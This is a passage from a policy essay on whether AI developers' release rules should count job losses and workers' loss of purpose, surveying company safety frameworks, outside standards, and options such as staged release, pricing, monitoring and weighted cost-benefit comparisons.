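This is a weak objection to the breast-scan system, because the women it saves would have their own purposes to pursue and it affects 3,000 radiologists, not most of humanity. It is a stronger objection to approving one product after another without looking at the total. The first radiologists to lose their work could retrain as other kinds of doctors. Once similar systems have taken over those specialties, that option is gone, and the same job loss does more harm than it would have a few years earlier.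 Developers could find a small harm and a large benefit in every product they assess, and be too optimistic each time because they assumed that the other professions would still be there. A developer can partly correct for this by estimating the loss in a job market where its rivals' products have succeeded too.

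## What AI developers assess now, and what counting purpose would change

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The rules cover weapons and loss of control over AI, among other dangers, but none sets a limit on how many people may lose their jobs or their sense of purpose. The companies also study jobs, and some of their staff write about purpose, but this work is separate from the rules that can delay a release.

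### What can delay a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms AI could cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
- It could stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind.
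- It has enough access and independence that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe.
- It could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which for now means AI research.

Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the AI research threshold. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic has not matched them. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its earlier commitment was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

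Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause like this also postpones any job losses the models would cause, but only as a side effect.

Anthropic also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, in which it has to explain whether the models' benefits to the world justify those risks. The policy limits the risks to catastrophic ones but doesn't limit the benefits. Under this wording, Anthropic could count cheaper customer service as a benefit without counting what call handlers lose.

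Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution small. The same reporting rule would be useful for loss of purpose. If the five companies with equivalent translation systems followed it, each would report the translators' whole loss next to its own counterfactual share, so nobody could read the five assessments and conclude that there was no harm.

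OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe harm and tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI treats a danger as relevant only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

Loss of purpose is plausible, and researchers can measure it, though mostly after a release. It could be severe if it affected enough people. But it would probably fail the last two tests, however many people it affected, because people lost their callings to machines long before AI, and the loss is often gradual and sometimes reversible. OpenAI can still deal with harms outside the framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion, for example, to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, its limits on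 political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might evade human control. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety review before an external launch. None of the levels concerns employment or purpose.

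### Where jobs, wellbeing and purpose appear

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how it responds to people in emotional distress, and it publishes the results with each model. These tests address the wellbeing of people who talk to the model, but not of people whose work it takes over.

Anthropic treats its work on jobs as research. It lists the Economic Index, which uses millions of anonymised conversations to track what people use its models for, under societal impact rather than risk assessment. The index can show that customers are automating a task instead of doing it together with the model. Like any usage log, it leaves out people who have lost their jobs. OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in 2025, measures how well models do work tasks from 44 occupations, but not what then happens to the people in those occupations.

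The Google DeepMind work closest to the subject of purpose is the review by Chan and colleagues, who call purely material support, such as a basic income, valuable but "highly insufficient". A company that accepted this would have to plan for more than replacing incomes, but Chan and colleagues state that their views are not necessarily Google DeepMind's policy.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei includes human purpose among the indirect risks of AI, but none of Anthropic's rules for releasing models reflects this. The nearest thing to a rule is his response to a related worry in the same essay, that AI might direct people's lives so closely that they have no freedom or pride in what they achieve. He proposes improving the constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants its model to have. Improving it could affect how the model responds to someone who asks for help, but not whether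 a hospital keeps its translators.

Amodei's proposals for legislation also omit purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic's separate economic policy proposals describe how governments could respond to different levels of disruption.

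### Whether outside rules cover the loss

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) lists the same four in the framework it wrote to comply with the code and with California law. Companies that follow the code must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health and to society as a whole. A company could decide that widespread loss of purpose is one of these, but the code doesn't list it.

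The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes an agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the controls have four layers and that Congress could later build on them. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own controls, so an audit would consider loss of purpose only if those controls already covered it.

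Two older voluntary documents come much closer. The engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7010, a guide to assessing how AI affects human wellbeing, in 2020. It has five steps:

1. The developer identifies the system's users and everyone else it could affect, and consults them.
2. The developer chooses indicators of wellbeing for these people from twelve areas, which include life satisfaction, mood, psychological wellbeing and work.
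3. The developer plans how to collect the data, and collects it.
4. The developer analyses the results and uses them to improve the system.
5. The developer repeats the process for as long as the system is in use.

A developer that followed these steps for a translation system would have to consider Denise, even though the hospital is the customer. Purpose fits under psychological wellbeing, and the developer could measure it with existing questionnaires.

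The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published its Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity in 2023. Under the guidelines, a developer first works through a list of signs that its system could improve or damage jobs. Good signs include new paid tasks and higher productivity for low-paid workers. Bad signs include the loss of a job's core tasks, less freedom in how people work and fewer chances to learn from colleagues. The developer then plans with the affected workers how to reduce the risks, and adopts recommended practices such as publicly committing to disclose severe effects on the labour market.

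IEEE 7010 is better for measuring purpose, while the guidelines are more useful for spotting a harmful design before anyone has data. Neither includes a threshold for unacceptable harm, and a company can ignore both without penalty.

### Decisions that could change

#### What to automate, and how much of it

A developer can start by automating the tasks that workers find pointless, which workers in the study by Ghia and colleagues were keenest to hand over. Nobody has yet shown that this makes their jobs more meaningful. The developer could also earn less, because according to Gans's theory a machine that takes over meaningful work can sell for more. This choice is only available for specialised products, since a company that sells a general model can't easily stop customers from using it for the tasks their staff enjoy.

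The developer can also build a tool that assists workers instead of replacing them. Ranjit and colleagues cite research on customer support in which generative AI was associated with about 14% higher productivity. Less experienced workers resolved about 35% more issues per hour. These are good results, but they measure output, not purpose, and they don't guarantee that everyone keeps their job. If the number of calls stays the same, an employer with 100 call handlers would need only about 88:

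100 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 88

Assistance may also be temporary. Amodei describes how AI companies find out what a model does badly, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them, so that most weaknesses disappear within months. If handlers keep the difficult calls only because the model can't yet manage them, they may not keep them for long. To protect the handlers' role, the developer would have to leave a person in charge even after the model could do the whole job. Customers would then save less, so the developer would probably have to charge less.

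#### Demonstrations and notice

A developer can demonstrate a system without presenting it as the end of a profession, for example by publishing its error rates and showing which parts of the job still need a person. This idea follows from the July version of Gans's theory, and has some support from the experiment in which people found a task less meaningful when they thought AI had done the creative work. Nobody has tested whether a more careful launch protects anyone's sense of purpose. The developer would give up some publicity. It might also be tempted to understate what the system can do, which would leave workers less time to prepare.

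Several months before launching a system, the developer could give them that time by telling professional associations, unions and training colleges what the system will do. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but developers have no similar duty. Chan and colleagues conclude that support should come early because the harm of losing a job begins at once.

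But advance notice of job losses can make people unhappy sooner. In Germany, workers' life satisfaction began to fall before they lost their jobs. In Marienthal, by contrast, people felt better while they were still waiting for a guaranteed job. A warning is therefore likely to do more good if it comes with an offer of retraining or other work. It can do harm if the forecast is wrong, as Hinton's was about radiologists, and rivals can also learn from it what the developer is about to launch.

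#### Staged release

A developer can sell a model to a few customers first, measure how it affects their staff and expand access only if the results are acceptable. Companies already limit early access for other reasons. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners for defensive security work, then to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. This shows that a company can restrict access to a valuable model, but not that doing so would protect anyone's sense of purpose.

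Delay costs the developer revenue and keeps the benefits from other customers. A short first stage could also end before most of the harm appears, because employers may take a year to reorganise their staff. And if work loses meaning as soon as people know that a machine can do it, restricting sales won't prevent the loss.

#### Steering customers towards growth

Amodei says Anthropic is "actively thinking" about how to steer customers towards doing more with the same staff.

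Pricing is one way a developer can influence whether customers replace staff with AI. A developer that charges for each call its agent resolves without a person earns more when the customer replaces staff, while one that charges for each employee who uses the tool loses revenue when the customer cuts jobs. A developer could also offer a discount to customers who promise not to cut jobs for two years. At Anthropic, a senior official already reviews major contracts to check that they fit the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the company could review contracts for job cuts in a similar way.

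There is no good evidence yet that any of this works. A customer could accept the discount, keep its current staff and stop hiring, which is mainly how young workers have lost out so far. Employers who want to cut jobs could also buy from another supplier.

#### Paying for monitoring or transition

Anthropic says it is investing $350 million in policy trials and in partnerships with governments, non-profits and universities. Its fellowship programme, Claude Corps, comes closer to replacing lost work. With an initial $150 million, it will train 1,000 people early in their careers and pay them to work full-time at non-profits for a year.

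The programme would provide colleagues, a timetable and a useful task as well as pay, and organised work of this kind helped people in Marienthal and in the Civilian Conservation Corps. But the initial commitment comes to $150,000 per fellow, so the same offer to 10,000 displaced workers would cost $1.5 billion. The programme also ends after a year and suits people at the start of a career better than someone like Denise. Funding research is cheaper and could indirectly help many more people, but researchers who depend on an AI company may be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass it.

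### Three ways to count purpose

Suppose a company has built an agent that can handle customer-service calls by itself, but could instead sell a version that suggests answers to human handlers. After talking to trial customers, the company expects 10,000 handlers to lose their jobs if it sells the agent that works alone and 2,000 if it sells the version that suggests answers. The figures in this example are invented.

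#### A condition that can block release

The company could decide not to release the agent if it lowers handlers' average sense of purpose by more than 0.2 standard deviations. It runs a trial with 350 handlers at sites that use the agent and 350 at similar sites that don't. The average sense of purpose is 0.15 standard deviations lower at the sites that use it, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.30.

The result could justify either decision. If the company must show that the harm is below the limit, it can't release the agent, because the true figure could be as high as 0.30. If it must hold back only when the trial shows that the harm exceeds the limit, it can release it. The second rule would also reward a careless company, since a smaller trial would be even less likely to show that the harm exceeds the limit.

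Managers can't easily trade away a blocking condition when a launch is worth a lot of money. But 0.2 is an arbitrary limit, and the rule doesn't account for how much good the product does. It could stop the release of the breast-scan system, even though that release would save hundreds of lives.

Conditions about the company's own conduct are easier to defend. For instance, the company could promise not to launch the agent until it has completed a baseline survey and its trial customers have told their staff what they plan to do. Anyone could check whether it had kept that promise, and it could still keep it if a rival launched.

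#### One factor among several

The company could instead compare the versions by adding up their effects. It would value a wellbeing-year at £13,000, the British Treasury's figure, and assume, as in the earlier worked estimate, that each person who loses a job loses 0.375 wellbeing-years. It would leave out lost wages because employers save the same amount.

| | Agent handles calls alone | Agent assists handlers |
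|---|---|---|
| Benefits to callers and businesses | £130 million | £88 million |
| Lost life satisfaction | −£49 million | −£10 million |
| Total without purpose | £81 million | £78 million |
| Handlers with a serious loss of purpose | 4,000 | 1,000 |

If the company leaves purpose out of the comparison, the version that works alone is ahead by £3 million. But that version causes a serious loss of purpose for 3,000 more people than the version that assists handlers. If the company thinks preventing one such loss is worth more than £1,000, beyond any fall in life satisfaction it has already counted, it should sell the version that assists handlers.

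With this method, a loss of purpose can change the decision without automatically settling it, and the company must state what it thinks the loss is worth. However, the result is easy to manipulate. If the sales team raised its estimate of the first version's benefits by 10%, the break-even figure would rise from £1,000 to about £5,300. The company should choose its weight for purpose before it sees the estimates, and publish both the weight and the estimates.

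#### A duty to monitor and publish

Under the third approach, the company can release whichever version it likes but must publish a forecast beforehand and the results afterwards. It would report how many handlers lost their jobs, how many young people its customers hired, and how the sense of purpose changed among handlers who stayed and those who left.

A survey large enough to detect a small average effect might need 4,660 people. At £50 per response, two rounds would cost at most £466,000, less than 0.4% of the benefits of the version that works alone. If 14,000 people lost their jobs instead of the 10,000 the company forecast, handlers at other firms could use the figure when negotiating with their employers, and the company would have to explain why its next forecast deserved more trust.

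But monitoring doesn't help the first 14,000 people to lose their jobs, and a company could publish bad results and carry on. Customers might also refuse to let it contact their staff. The duty would be stronger if the company promised in advance to stop signing new customers when job losses exceeded its forecast by, say, a quarter. Losses of 14,000, 40% above the forecast, would require it to stop.

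For this agent, monitoring with a promise like that is the most defensible choice. Existing measures of purpose can detect a problem across thousands of workers, but they are too imprecise to decide a release from a small trial. The company can still use the weighted comparison to choose between the two versions, because it has to choose one.

### Competition and antitrust law

A company that adopts any of these measures alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Competition already weakens companies' rules for much more serious risks. AiNews reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest standards alone, arguing that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Companies are unlikely to make firmer promises about protecting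 people's sense of purpose than about preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve standards, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Publishing what happens to workers could spread in the same way if recruits cared about it. Expensive measures, such as selling only the version that assists handlers, seem less likely to spread this way, because customers who want to cut jobs would press developers not to adopt them.

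An agreement among AI companies to limit what they sell would usually be illegal in the United States, even if their motives were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. European law has a similar prohibition but exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers.

An agreement between companies not to automate customer service would therefore be very risky. Companies have more freedom to develop a common method of measuring purpose, as long as they don't also agree on prices, customers or launch dates. Each can decide for itself to publish the results. A law could require all of them to run the same survey, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for running it alone or have to make a deal with its rivals.
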